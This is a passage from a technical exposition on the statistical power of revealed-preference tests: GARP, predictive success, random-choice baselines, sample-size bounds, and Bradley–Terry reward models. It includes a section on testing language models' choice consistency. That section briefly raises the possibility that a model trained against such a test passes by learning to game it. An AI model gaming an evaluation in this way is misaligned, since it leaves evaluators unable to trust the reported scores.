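Starting from a single comparison, which has two possible answers, the rule gives the probability that a linear reward with d features fits k comparisons answered at random. It equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The traveller's three comparisons involved two features, money and time, so the probability is that of at most one head in two tosses. This is 75%, which matches the six out of eight answer patterns that the model allowed.

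With ten features, the pass rates are as follows.

| Comparisons | Pass rate of random answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The pass rate is 50% whenever there are twice as many comparisons as features. A perfect fit to 15 comparisons would therefore be poor evidence for a reward with ten features, even though the model is refutable. The formula gives the highest possible pass rate, because random answers fit no more often, and usually less often, when the comparisons are not in general position, for instance because some are repeats.

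Ellis and Huang gave their language model thirteen comparisons for each subject. That many would be a strong test of a linear reward with three features, since only 1.9% of people answering at random would pass. With seven features, 61% would pass, so an observer who adds features to improve the fit also weakens the test.

In large models, the share of random answerers who can be fitted perfectly drops abruptly as comparisons are added. Suppose a developer fits only the 4,096 weights in the last layer of a reward model. The model would fit about 98% of random answerers perfectly after 8,000 comparisons, but only about 1% after 8,400. A developer with several thousand comparisons could easily have too few to catch someone choosing at random, and would see nothing unusual in the fit.

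### Subtracting the passes that chance would produce

When 90% of people pass a test, the theory has done well if 10% of random choosers would pass, and badly if 95% would. In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed combining the two rates into a measure of *predictive success*, r − a, where r is the share of people who pass and a is the share of possible behaviour that would pass. For purchases, economists usually set a to 1 minus Bronars's power. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means people pass as often as random choosers would.

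Beatty and Crawford applied this measure to revealed preference, using a large panel survey of Spanish households. They concluded that it can lead economists "radically to reassess" how well their theory performs. Demuynck's *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (2015) shows how large the reassessment can be. He also used Spanish survey data, on 671 households that bought tobacco in each of eight quarters, and divided their spending into 14 categories. For each household, he simulated 1,000 sets of random purchases from the same budgets.

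He tested four models. The first, which GARP tests, is utility maximization with no further restriction. In the *life-cycle* model, a household plans its spending to maximize the discounted sum of its quarterly utility. The *habit* model lets last quarter's tobacco affect this quarter's utility. In the *addiction* model, tobacco adds to a stock of addiction that gradually wears off. The pass rates below follow from the scores he published.

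| Model | Households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stable utility function | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| Life-cycle | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Habit | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| Addiction | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

Utility maximization fit the households extremely well, but random purchases passed its test almost as often. The 95% confidence interval for its score, −0.008 to 0.033, includes zero. This is probably because prices and incomes changed too little over two years for the budgets to cross much. The addiction model scored much higher, although nearly half of the households failed it. Its score is the only one of the four whose interval clearly excludes zero.

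Dividing r by a, instead of subtracting a from r, moves the life-cycle model to first place. Only one household in 671 passed its test, but random purchases passed even less often, so the ratio is 6.7. It would be strange to prefer a model that the other 670 households contradict. Selten gave axioms that lead to subtraction, but Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other measures.

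Predictive success describes a group. For one person, r is either 1 or 0, so Bob's pass on his two original budgets would score 1/9 and a failure would score −8/9. Tests of the score are also unreliable for small groups. In Demuynck's simulations, a test with an intended error rate of 5% wrongly rejected a true score of zero 18% of the time with ten data sets and 5% of the time with 250.

### What it costs to forgive small violations

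Observers often accept people whose efficiency index is a little below 1, because a small slip does not show that someone lacks a stable preference. This also lets more random choosers pass. On Bob's two budgets, the power is 11.1% if the observer accepts only exact consistency. If the observer accepts any index of at least 0.95, the power falls to 9%, because a purchase must then include fewer than 3 units of the relevant good, rather than fewer than 3⅓, to contribute to a failure. With a cutoff of 0.9, the power is 7.1%.

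Andreoni and colleagues made this calculation for two real experiments. The first tested altruism. Subjects divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and the value of a token to each of them varied between budgets. The second used more budgets and tested attitudes to risk. Subjects could accept a smaller prize for a higher chance of winning it. The table gives the share of real subjects who passed, the share of uniformly random choosers who would have passed, and the difference between the two.

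| Requirement | Altruism: real, random, difference | Risk: real, random, difference |
|---|---|---|
| No violation of GARP | 91%, 25%, 0.66 | 56%, 9%, 0.47 |
| Index of at least 0.95 | 98%, 41%, 0.57 | 86%, 20%, 0.66 |
| Index of at least 0.90 | 99%, 54%, 0.45 | 93%, 32%, 0.61 |

Tolerating small violations helps the test distinguish subjects from random choosers in the risk experiment, because 30% of subjects had only small violations, while the pass rate of random choosers rose by just 11 points. In the altruism experiment, nearly everybody passed the exact test, so tolerance mostly raised the pass rate of random choosers. Which experiment looks like better evidence for stable preferences depends on the cutoff, so an observer who picks the cutoff after seeing the data can make the theory look better than it is. Reporting the results at several cutoffs makes this harder.

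### Nobody chooses uniformly

The obvious objection to Bronars's method is that even people with no stable preference do not choose like Becker's consumer. They might copy their friends, favour round numbers, or buy whatever they bought last time. In *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, Hjertstrand (2019) reports that several economists have criticized uniform choice as too naive, and cites Varian's reply that an observer with the same data has few alternatives.

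A test can have high power against uniform random choice but almost none in the range of options people actually choose. If budgets cross only around options nobody wants, random choosers will often choose there and violate GARP, but real people will not, whether or not they have stable preferences. Bronars was aware of this and also proposed random spending centred on people's average spending, though most later researchers have used the uniform version.

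Andreoni and colleagues suggest building the random choosers from real choices. On each budget, the observer picks a subject at random and copies that subject's purchase. Suppose Ann and Bob both face the budgets with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1). Ann likes the second good and buys (2, 4) and then (2, 6). Bob likes the first good and buys (6, 2) and then (4, 2). Neither violates GARP, but a simulated person who copies Ann first and Bob second buys (2, 4) and then (4, 2), which does. This is the only one of the four equally likely combinations that violates GARP, so the power is 25%, more than twice what Bronars's method gives.

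If Ann had bought (4, 3) and (3, 4) instead, and Bob (6, 2) and (2, 6), no combination of their choices would violate GARP, so the power would be zero. Bronars's method would still give 11%, because it doesn't depend on what they bought.

This method breaks the link between a person's choices, which is a problem because somebody who likes the second good on one budget will probably like it on the next, even if they are not fully consistent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted version that mostly copies subjects whose other choices were similar. Another method keeps each subject's own choices and adds random errors to them. The table compares the power of the exact test under these alternatives.

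| How the simulated people choose | Altruism | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly on each budget | 75% | 91% |
| At random around the average spending | 44% | 86% |
| By copying any subject | 77% | 75% |
| By copying mostly similar subjects | 36% | 49% |
| As a real subject did, with errors of about 10% of the budget | 26% | 58% |

Among the real subjects, 9% violated GARP in the altruism experiment and 44% in the risk experiment. The power of the altruism experiment could be from 26% to 77%, depending on how the observer defines a person without a stable preference.

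No calculation can settle which row is right. The weighted method has a setting for how similar the copied subjects must be, and Andreoni and colleagues say that it has no clearly best value. At the strictest setting they tried, only 15% of the simulated people in the altruism experiment violated GARP, because they were nearly identical to the real subjects. A perfectly realistic simulation of people with stable preferences would never violate GARP, so it could not serve as an alternative to compare them with.

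Hjertstrand's solution is to allocate only a fraction λ of each budget at random and let the rest follow the person's actual purchases. The observer then reports the test's power for every λ from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, all the spending is random, and the method is the same as Bronars's.

Suppose Bob bought (4, 3) and (3, 4), and let λ be the share of his spending that is random. If λ is below 1/6, he cannot violate GARP on these two budgets, because his real purchases are too far from the region where the two choices would conflict. The test's power is 1.8% when λ is 1/4 and 7.1% when λ is 1/2. If he had bought (6, 2) and (2, 6), the power would be zero until λ passed 4/9, so the same budgets would be a much weaker test. Hjertstrand found that the power was sensitive to λ for many subjects in two altruism experiments.

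### How close a person came to failing

Andreoni and colleagues also propose measures that need no random chooser. Their *Afriat power index* reverses the efficiency index, in that the observer expands the budgets until a violation appears instead of shrinking them until one disappears. When Bob bought (4, 3) and (3, 4), each bundle would have cost 11 on the other occasion, when he had 10. His budgets would have to grow by 10% before his choices conflicted, so his index is 1.1. If he had bought (6, 2) and (2, 6), it would be 1.4.

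A power index close to 1 means that a small change in the person's choices could have produced a violation. Andreoni and colleagues suggest using the same tolerance in both directions, so an observer who accepts an efficiency index of 0.95 should regard a test as sensitive only if its power index is at most 1.05. Bob's test, with a power index of 1.1, would not qualify.

By this standard, 83% of the people without violations in the altruism experiment had faced a sensitive test. Of all its subjects, 2% had serious violations and 16% had passed a test too weak to be informative. In the risk experiment, 15% had serious violations and 10% had passed a weak test. The altruism experiment looks much stronger here than in the simulations because its budgets crossed near many subjects' choices.

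One pair of budgets that cross near the person's choices is enough for a good score on the index, even if the rest of the experiment could not have caught a violation. A good score also does not show that a violation was likely. In the altruism experiment, 28% of subjects kept all the tokens every time. Such a person would have to make large errors to contradict themselves, so Andreoni and colleagues found it very difficult to design a powerful test for them.

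The observer can catch more random choosers by setting each budget after seeing the person's earlier purchases. After Bob buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2), nothing he buys at prices (2, 1) with 10 to spend can conflict with that purchase, because (4, 3) would cost 11. If he has 11 to spend instead, Bob violates GARP whenever he buys fewer than 3 units of the second good, and a random purchase would violate it 27% of the time.

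### Making random choice the default

All these methods start from the hypothesis that a person has a stable preference and check whether the data could have refuted it. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the shopper chooses at random until there is strong evidence of approximate utility maximization.

Their random shopper picks the proportions of the goods without looking at prices or income, then buys as much as the budget allows. If the shopper ignores the budgets, every pairing of the observed proportions with the observed budgets was equally likely. The observer can therefore shuffle the proportions among the budgets, calculate the efficiency index each time, and see how often it is at least as high as the index for the actual choices. The observer does not need to know how likely the shopper was to pick each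 set of proportions.

In one example, a shopper made nine purchases with an efficiency index of 0.984. Of the 362,880 ways to shuffle those purchases, 2.49% gave an index at least that high, so the observer can reject random choice at the usual 5% level but not at 1%. Comparing the index with those of the shuffles replaces the arbitrary cutoff of 0.95 with one that depends on the person's own budgets and purchases.

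The test needs at least four purchases to reject random choice at the 5% level. It measures the share of possible orderings that do at least as well as the real one, counting the real one itself. Bob's two purchases have only two orderings, so that share is at least one half. With three purchases, it is at least one in six. With four, it can be as low as one in 24, but only if the real ordering does better than all the others.

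In simulations with two goods and shoppers who wasted at most 1% of their budgets, the test rejected random choice at the 5% level for 2% of shoppers after six purchases, 22% after eight, 63% after ten, and practically all after 14. More goods made the test stronger. With 16 goods, it rejected random choice for 53% of shoppers after six purchases and 98% after eight.

Cherchye and colleagues then applied the test to real data from a laboratory experiment on giving and from supermarket purchases. Each subject in the experiment made 50 choices. The supermarket data covered the food purchases of 494 consumers over two years, in up to 26 four-week periods.

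| Data and model | Random choice rejected at 5% | Random choice rejected at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, two goods | 82% | 72% |
| Laboratory, three goods | 92% | 83% |
| Supermarket, any utility function | 30% | 10% |
| Supermarket, quasi-linear utility | 39% | 24% |

The supermarket shoppers had a median efficiency index of 0.97, which would comfortably pass Varian's cutoff. But for most of them, shuffling the purchases often gave an index just as high. The evidence that these people were maximizing anything is therefore much weaker than their scores suggest.

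The last row adds the assumption that utility is *quasi-linear*, meaning that money left over for other things always has the same value to the shopper. Real purchases fitted this stricter model less well, with a median index of 0.84, but they were easier to distinguish from random purchases, which fitted it even worse. As with the Spanish households, adding a restriction strengthened the evidence even though it lowered the fit.

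The method can also miss stable preferences. If someone always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, shuffling their purchases changes nothing, so the observer can never reject random choice. Failing to reject random choice is therefore not evidence that a person is choosing at random. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such fixed-proportion preferences from their definition of utility maximization. They also acknowledge that random choice can be defined in other ways, such as random shares of spending instead of random proportions of goods.

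The sensible default depends on the observer's purpose. An economist who assumes utility maximization in a large model may reasonably keep that assumption until the data contradict it. Someone who claims to have discovered a particular person's preference should have to show that the person's choices are better organized than shuffled ones.

### Language models with nearly perfect scores

In 2023, Chen and colleagues also tested whether a language model's choices were consistent with GARP, giving GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four settings: risk, time, food, and sharing money with another person. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments.

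In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models, which have since been overtaken by newer ones. Each model divided 100 points between two accounts on 25 budgets, and the researchers ran the whole exercise 100 times. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average indices between 0.994 and 1.000. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994. In comparable human experiments, the averages ranged from about 0.86 to 0.98.

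These tests could rule out uniformly random choice, since simulated random agents scored significantly lower than all four models. But a model that put 50 points in each account every time, without reading the exchange rates, would have a perfect index of 1, because somebody maximizing the product of the two quantities would also spend half of the budget on each good. We therefore cannot tell from the index alone whether a model weighed the options or repeated a simple rule.

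Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, so there is no need to check for longer cycles. Problems with more goods and budgets would be more demanding, and having a language model answer thousands of them costs little. However, more goods do not guarantee a stronger test. The Spanish households bought 14 categories of goods, and random purchases still passed 91% of the time.

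The format of the questions can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues found that the two smaller models became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or choose from a list of options, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Giving the models different personas made no significant difference, although Andrews cites another study in which assigning expert roles substantially reduced consistency. A score from one kind of prompt may therefore not apply to others.

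Andrews proposes using these tests in training as well as evaluation, by penalizing a model in proportion to how far its efficiency index falls below 1. He recommends drawing the prices at random, because a choice that lies exactly where two budgets cross can violate GARP and still have an index of 1. Such training might make models more consistent, but a model could then pass because it had learned how to pass the test, like the economists in Harbaugh's pilot. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly consistent model could be pursuing terrible goals, since GARP requires only that some utility function fits its choices.

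## How many choices reveal a departure of a given size

With fourteen purchases each, Cherchye and colleagues could distinguish practically all of their simulated shoppers, who chose between two goods, from random ones. But real people without stable preferences rarely choose at random, and some may differ from a utility maximizer only by buying a little more of whatever the shop displays near the door. Detecting a difference that small usually takes more data.

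Gauthier and colleagues imagine an analyst who has seen a shopper make ten grocery purchases at different prices and found no violation of GARP. The shopper may be consistent, or ten purchases may be too few to reveal an inconsistency. Gauthier and colleagues ask how many purchases would reveal a departure of a given size, ε.

### Measuring a departure

Each shopper in their analysis has a *choice function*, which gives the bundle the shopper would buy at any prices p and income I. The observer draws budgets at random from a fixed source and sees what the shopper buys. The distance between two choice functions is the average distance between the bundles they give on these budgets. If Bob buys exactly what Ann would buy on half of the budgets, and a bundle one unit away from hers on the other half, the distance between them is 0.5. Bob's distance from a preference model is his distance from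 the closest shopper whose preference is in the model.

Bronars had to specify how an inconsistent shopper chooses. Gauthier and colleagues instead want to catch every shopper more than ε from the model, provided that their purchases respond smoothly to prices and income. To make this precise, they assume that the choice function is *Lipschitz continuous*. This means that there is a number L, the Lipschitz constant, for which

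|x(p, I) − x(p′, I′)| ≤ L · |(p, I) − (p′, I′)|

for every pair of budgets. The bundle never moves more than L times as far as the budget does. If L is 2 and one price rises by 0.1, the new bundle is at most 0.2 away from the old one. The observer has to know L in advance.

### From a close fit to a refutation

Suppose L is 2 and the observer has seen what Bob buys on one budget. Any smooth choice function that fits the data agrees with Bob there. On a budget 0.1 away, Bob's bundle and the one the function predicts each differ from the observed bundle by at most 0.2, so they are at most 0.4 apart. As the observer draws more budgets, a typical new budget lies closer to one already observed. With enough budgets, every smooth choice function that fits the data is, with high probability, within ε of Bob's.

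If every utility maximizer is more than ε from Bob, none of them can then fit his purchases, and the exact test rejects the model. If Bob maximizes utility, his own choice function fits his purchases, so the test never rejects the model.

The theorem that Gauthier and colleagues prove applies to any preference model with an exact test. For every ε and δ, there is a number of random budgets n(ε, δ) that gives the test a power of at least 1 − δ against every smooth choice function more than ε from the model. With ℓ goods, this number is at most on the order of

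(1/ε²) · [ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)],

which they derive from Beigman and Vohra's learning bounds.

The number of goods appears in the exponent because the budgets have to cover a space with one dimension for each price and one for income. Ten evenly spaced values in each dimension make 1,000 budgets for two goods, 100,000 for four, and 100 billion for ten. If only the ratio of prices to income matters, the space has one fewer dimension. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra choices, because δ appears only in a logarithm.

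The theorem does not quite cover GARP. Its proof compares Bob only with utility maximizers whose purchases also respect the constant L, but data pass GARP if any well-behaved utility function fits them, even one that makes purchases jump when prices change slightly. Bob's data might pass only because a function with such jumps fits them. Gauthier and colleagues treat Afriat's inequalities as the exact test, but their proof strictly requires a test that also checks for smoothness.

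### What could have gone unseen

Many observers already have their data and cannot choose the sample size. They can instead use the theorem in reverse, to find the smallest departure that the test is guaranteed to detect with a given number of purchases and a given confidence. If the test finds no departure, a smaller one may still exist.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for four goods grows as 1/ε⁷, so doubling the number of purchases makes the smallest departure guaranteed to be detectable only about 9% smaller.

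Suppose Bob passes a test that would catch any departure above 0.5 with 90% probability. The observer can conclude only that a larger departure would probably have shown up. The probability that Bob is within 0.5 of the model need not be 90%, because it also depends on how common larger departures are among people like him.

Even if Bob is consistent, the observer may know what he would buy without knowing his whole ranking. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) studies shoppers with smooth preferences. If the observer keeps adding budgets until they cover the whole range, the purchases eventually reveal which of two given bundles the shopper prefers, unless the shopper is indifferent. But after any fixed number of purchases, the observer still cannot rank some pairs.

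For some purposes, a good approximation to Bob's purchases is enough. Gauthier and colleagues show how to put a margin of error on quantities such as the income that would compensate Bob for a price rise. If every choice function within ε of his gives an answer within $2 of the correct one, the observer can report the answer from any function that fits the observed purchases, plus or minus $2. With enough purchases, the correct answer lies in this range with probability at least 1 − δ.

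### Sample sizes for simulated shoppers

The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give a number of purchases. Gauthier and colleagues therefore simulated 500 shoppers choosing among four goods. They started with *Cobb–Douglas* shoppers, who spend a fixed share of their income on each good, then perturbed their purchases.

The perturbation broke a symmetry that utility maximization requires. Suppose a $1 rise in the price of tea makes a utility maximizer buy 0.3 more units of coffee, once their income is adjusted so that they can still afford their old bundle. A $1 rise in the price of coffee, with the same adjustment, must then make them buy 0.3 more units of tea. (Strictly, this holds for responses to very small price changes, scaled up to $1.) In the simulations, ε measures the total asymmetry across two pairs of goods, not the average distance between bundles. If both pairs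 are equally asymmetric, ε is roughly the gap between the two responses in each pair. The responses might be 0.30 and 0.28 when ε is 0.02, and 0.30 and 0.05 when ε is 0.25.

Prices ranged from 0.01 to 10 and incomes from 1 to 6. For each ε from 0.02 to 0.25, in steps of 0.01, Gauthier and colleagues found the smallest number of purchases n at which a test rejected at least 90% of the shoppers. They tested four models:

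- General utility maximization, which GARP tests.
- *Homotheticity*, under which a shopper buys goods in the same proportions at every income.
- Weak separability, under which the ranking of some goods does not depend on the others.
- Expected utility with two equally likely states of the world.

They then summarized the results with the formula log n = β₀ + β₁ log ε. The table gives their coefficients and the resulting sample sizes.

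| Model | β₀ | β₁ | Purchases at ε = 0.02 | Purchases at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 2.6448 | −0.4573 | 84 | 27 |
| Homotheticity | 2.3719 | −0.0135 | 11 | 11 |
| Weak separability | 2.0862 | −0.3363 | 30 | 13 |
| Expected utility | 0.7681 | −0.5589 | 19 | 5 |

These sample sizes assume natural logarithms. Gauthier and colleagues also fitted two formulas that use ε and 1/ε in place of log ε, and the three roughly agree only if log ε is natural. If log n were in base ten, even the largest departure would take about 1,900 purchases to detect under utility maximization, but Gauthier and colleagues describe the samples needed for large departures as small to moderate. The other two formulas give 62 and 111 instead of the table's 84, so the figures are only approximate.

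By these estimates, 50 purchases would reliably reveal a departure from utility maximization of about 0.06, while eight would not reliably reveal any departure in the simulated range. Hjertstrand reports that subjects in one well-known altruism experiment made either eight or eleven decisions. The estimates do not apply directly to that experiment, because it had two goods and the experimenters chose the budgets, but they suggest how large a departure a short test can miss.

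Halving ε raises the required number of purchases by about 37% in the simulations, but it raises the theoretical bound for four goods roughly 128-fold. The bound covers every smooth departure, including one confined to a small range of budgets that the observer rarely samples. The simulated departure affects purchases on all budgets, so it is much easier to detect. When Gauthier and colleagues concentrated most of the asymmetry in one pair of goods, the tests ranked in a similar order.

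### Why narrower models fail sooner

All the simulated shoppers violated all four models, but the observer needed far fewer purchases to refute the three narrower ones. Each narrower model is a special case of utility maximization, so it rules out any data that no utility function fits, along with some data that GARP allows.

Suppose Bob has 10 to spend at prices (1, 2) and buys (2, 4). He then has 20 to spend at prices (2, 1) and buys (8, 4). The second bundle would have cost 16 on the first occasion, more than he had, so the two purchases satisfy GARP. But if his preferences are homothetic, then with half the money at the second prices he would have been willing to buy half the second bundle, (4, 2). That purchase and his purchase of (2, 4) would together violate GARP, so his two actual purchases refute homotheticity.

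The theorem's bound is the same for all four models because it depends on the choice functions the observer considers possible, not on the model being tested. Some models are easier to refute than others because they are farther from Bob. Removing members from a model either increases the distance from Bob to its nearest member or leaves it unchanged. Somebody 0.02 from utility maximization might be 0.5 from homotheticity, which makes homotheticity much easier to refute. This probably explains the flat row in the table. Gauthier and colleagues built their perturbation from a term in the square of income, so even a small perturbation changes the proportions in which a shopper buys goods as income rises.

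They rank the models by β₀, and in that ranking homotheticity takes more purchases to refute than any model except general utility maximization. But β₀ describes a departure of 1, four times the largest they simulated. Within the simulated range, homotheticity always takes fewer purchases to refute than weak separability, and for departures below about 0.05 it takes the fewest of all the models.

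Failure rates for different models are therefore as hard to compare as those for different experiments. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that GARP may seem successful partly because its test misses small departures, and that expected utility may fail often partly because its test detects negligible ones.

The exact test for weak separability is NP-hard, so the simulations checked only some of the conditions that a separable shopper must meet. A complete test would need no more purchases, and might need fewer. Gauthier and colleagues also propose a different kind of test for such models. The observer picks any smooth choice function that fits the data, measures how badly it violates the model, and rejects the model if the violation exceeds a threshold. For homotheticity, the violation is how far purchases depart from a straight-line increase with income. However, this test can reject a consistent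 shopper, with probability up to δ.

They also suggest reducing the required sample by narrowing the range of choice functions the observer considers possible, and they cite Balcan and colleagues, whose bounds for linear utility are much smaller. This can help test one kind of utility function against another, but it cannot help detect people who have no utility function, because everybody with linear utility is a utility maximizer.

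### Conditions that real data rarely meet

Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly existence results, partly because the Lipschitz constant L may be hard to determine. Data can show that an assumed L is too small. If a bundle moved by 3 when the budget moved by 1, L must be at least 3. But no finite set of purchases can show that L is large enough, because Bob might behave differently between the budgets the observer saw. A shopper who always buys the cheaper of two brands has a stable preference but switches all at once when the prices cross, so no value of L describes this shopper.

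A large but finite L can also make the bound useless. A Cobb–Douglas shopper who has an income of 6 and spends a quarter of it on one good buys 150 units at a price of 0.01 and 75 at 0.02, so L must be at least 7,500 for the prices in the simulations. With four goods, the factor (L/ε)⁵ is then more than 10¹⁹ for any ε below 1. An earlier version of the paper by Kübler and colleagues showed that the observer need not know L if the budgets come from a uniform distribution, but did not explain how to calculate the constants that would replace it.

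The sample sizes from the simulations avoid this problem but are probably too small for real data. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their prices varied more than prices usually do, which favoured the tests. In the simulations, one good could cost hundreds of times as much as another on one occasion and far less than the other on the next, so budgets often crossed sharply. If a supermarket's prices vary by only 10 or 20%, the same number of purchases will reveal much less.

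The theorem holds for any source of budgets, even one whose budgets never cross, because ε is the distance from utility maximization on budgets from that same source. If Bob's income always grows faster than prices, some utility function fits whatever he buys, so his ε may be close to zero. He could still be very inconsistent on other budgets, but the theorem would not apply to them.

The situations in which people make choices are not a random sample. Prices follow trends, and shoppers choose where to shop. People who avoid temptation, like the agent in Evans and colleagues' example that walks around the donut store, rarely face the choices that would reveal their inconsistency. An AI assistant that decides which options to show its user creates a similar problem, because its earlier guesses affect the data it later uses to check them.

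The analysis also assumes that Bob would always buy the same bundle on the same budget. If his tastes depend on his mood, he has no such choice function, so his distance from the model is undefined. Gauthier and colleagues added random errors to the simulated purchases and found similar power curves. But errors can also make a consistent shopper violate GARP, and a power curve does not show how often this happens.

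### The size of a departure from an inferred reward

Gauthier and colleagues say their approach works for choices from other kinds of menu, as long as the observer can learn from a finite sample how the person would choose. For a reward function inferred from choices between pairs of options, a natural ε is the share of questions for which even the best reward function in the model would predict the person's answer wrongly. The distance between reward numbers would be a poor measure, because only their order affects the predicted choices.

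The questions should come from the situations in which the system will act. An observer might also weight each wrong prediction by how much it would harm the person, because recommending the wrong film matters less than recommending the wrong operation.

If the model contains a finite number of reward functions, the calculation needs no Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are 100 candidate reward functions, and each would mispredict at least 10% of Bob's choices. The probability that a particular candidate fits n random choices is at most 0.9ⁿ, so the probability that any of them fits is at most 100 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound falls below 10% after 66 choices.

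| Candidate reward functions | Choices needed if each mispredicts 10% | Choices needed if each mispredicts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 688 |
| 1,000,000 | 153 | 1,604 |

Revealing a departure takes little more than twice as many choices when there are 10,000 times as many candidate reward functions, but about ten times as many when the departure is one tenth as large. A similar calculation works for a model with infinitely many reward functions if its VC dimension is finite.

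Ellis and Huang's thirteen choices per subject would guarantee 90% power against the 100 candidates only if every candidate mispredicted at least 42% of the person's choices. Any candidate would mispredict 50% of the answers of someone who chose by tossing a coin, so the guarantee covers only people whose choices are nearly that unpredictable. The test might also detect smaller departures, especially if many candidates make the same predictions. But if the model can reproduce every possible pattern of answers to any number of questions, ε is zero for everyone and there is no departure to detect.

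## Noisy choices and the reward models fitted to them

Counting a reward function's wrong predictions makes sense only if Bob would answer the same question the same way every time, and people often don't. Someone may choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu, which contradicts every strict ranking. AI developers therefore usually fit models that predict the probability of each choice, so that an occasional reversal does not count against the model. Such a model is easier to fit, but refuting it takes different evidence.

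### Scores that predict frequencies

Under *Boltzmann choice*, the probability that a person chooses option x from a menu is proportional to exp(βU(x)). U(x) is the option's score, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the scores. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the option with the highest score. The softmax planner described earlier applies the same rule to actions.

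With only two options, and with β absorbed into the scores, this becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(y) − U(x))).

The odds of x over y are the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y. Under this model, the logarithm of the odds is U(x) − U(y). If the two scores are equal, the person chooses x half the time. If x scores 1 higher than y, they choose x 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%.

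Choices cannot separate β from the scores, because doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A large gap between two scores may therefore mean the person cares a lot about the difference, or only that they answer carefully.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams, where the randomness comes from the games.

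In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) attribute the randomness in choices between chatbot answers to differences among evaluators. They suppose that every answer has a fixed true score, and that each evaluator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between the two biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the share of evaluators who prefer one answer to the other follows the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a similar model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Both models assume that the biases favour neither answer on average. If most evaluators share a systematic mistake, such as being too impressed by long answers, the fitted scores will include it.

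### Why no answers can contradict the model

Suppose Bob's scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, he chooses A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and C over A with probability 0.12. If his answers are independent, he makes all three choices with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The model therefore allows for this cycle, which no strict ranking could explain.

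Each answer has a positive probability, so any other list of answers is possible too, however long or strange. Strictly speaking, the model therefore rules out no data set and has no empirical content. It restricts only the probabilities, which an observer must estimate from repeated answers. A test can show that the answers would have been very unlikely under any scores, but it will sometimes reject the model when it is true.

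A person who tosses a coin for every answer also fits the model perfectly, with equal scores. Random choosers usually fail a good test of GARP, but no amount of data would expose them in a test of Bradley–Terry. Evidence of a preference has to come from differences between the scores. If Bob chooses A over B 80 times out of 100, for example, his scores are almost certainly unequal. The observer should also vary the order of the options, because Bob might tend to pick whichever comes first.

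### The condition on loops

The log-odds of A over B are U(A) − U(B), those of B over C are U(B) − U(C), and those of C over A are U(C) − U(A). The three sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. The log-odds around a loop of any length sum to zero for the same reason.

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores fits them. The observer can give one option a score of 0 and find each other option's score by adding the log-odds along a path of comparisons leading to it. Every path to an option gives the same score, since two paths with different totals would together make a loop whose sum was not zero. The Bradley–Terry model therefore requires only that this condition hold and that every probability lie strictly between 0 and 1.

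If Bob chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the condition requires him to choose A over C 88% of the time. If he does so only 73% of the time, he still favours the higher option in every pair from the ranking A, B, C, but no scores fit his probabilities. The model is therefore stricter than the hypothesis that Bob has a ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. An observer would need about 160 answers to each of the three questions to have a 90% chance of detecting this violation at the 5% significance level.

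Larger violations are easier to detect. Under the loop condition, the circle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is as likely as its reverse, whatever the scores are. An observer can therefore ask the three questions in repeated rounds and look only at the rounds that produce a circle. If the first six circles all run in the same direction, the observer can reject the model at the 5% level, because this has a 1 in 32 chance of happening under the model. Someone who made each of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A 75% of the time would typically produce six circles in about 14 rounds, nearly all in the same direction.

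Both calculations assume that each answer is independent of the earlier ones. If Bob remembers what he said last time and repeats it, 160 answers may provide little more information than one.

### Counting the restrictions

Suppose the data compare m different pairs among n options, and the options form c connected groups, where two options are in the same group if a chain of comparisons links them. The model is fitted to m log-odds, one for each pair. These depend only on differences between scores within a group, so the observer can set one score in each group to zero, which leaves n − c free scores. The model therefore places m − (n − c) = m − n + c independent restrictions on the log-odds.

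| Comparisons | Options (n) | Pairs (m) | Groups (c) | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses to each of 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One loop around ten options | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Four responses to one prompt, in all six pairs | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
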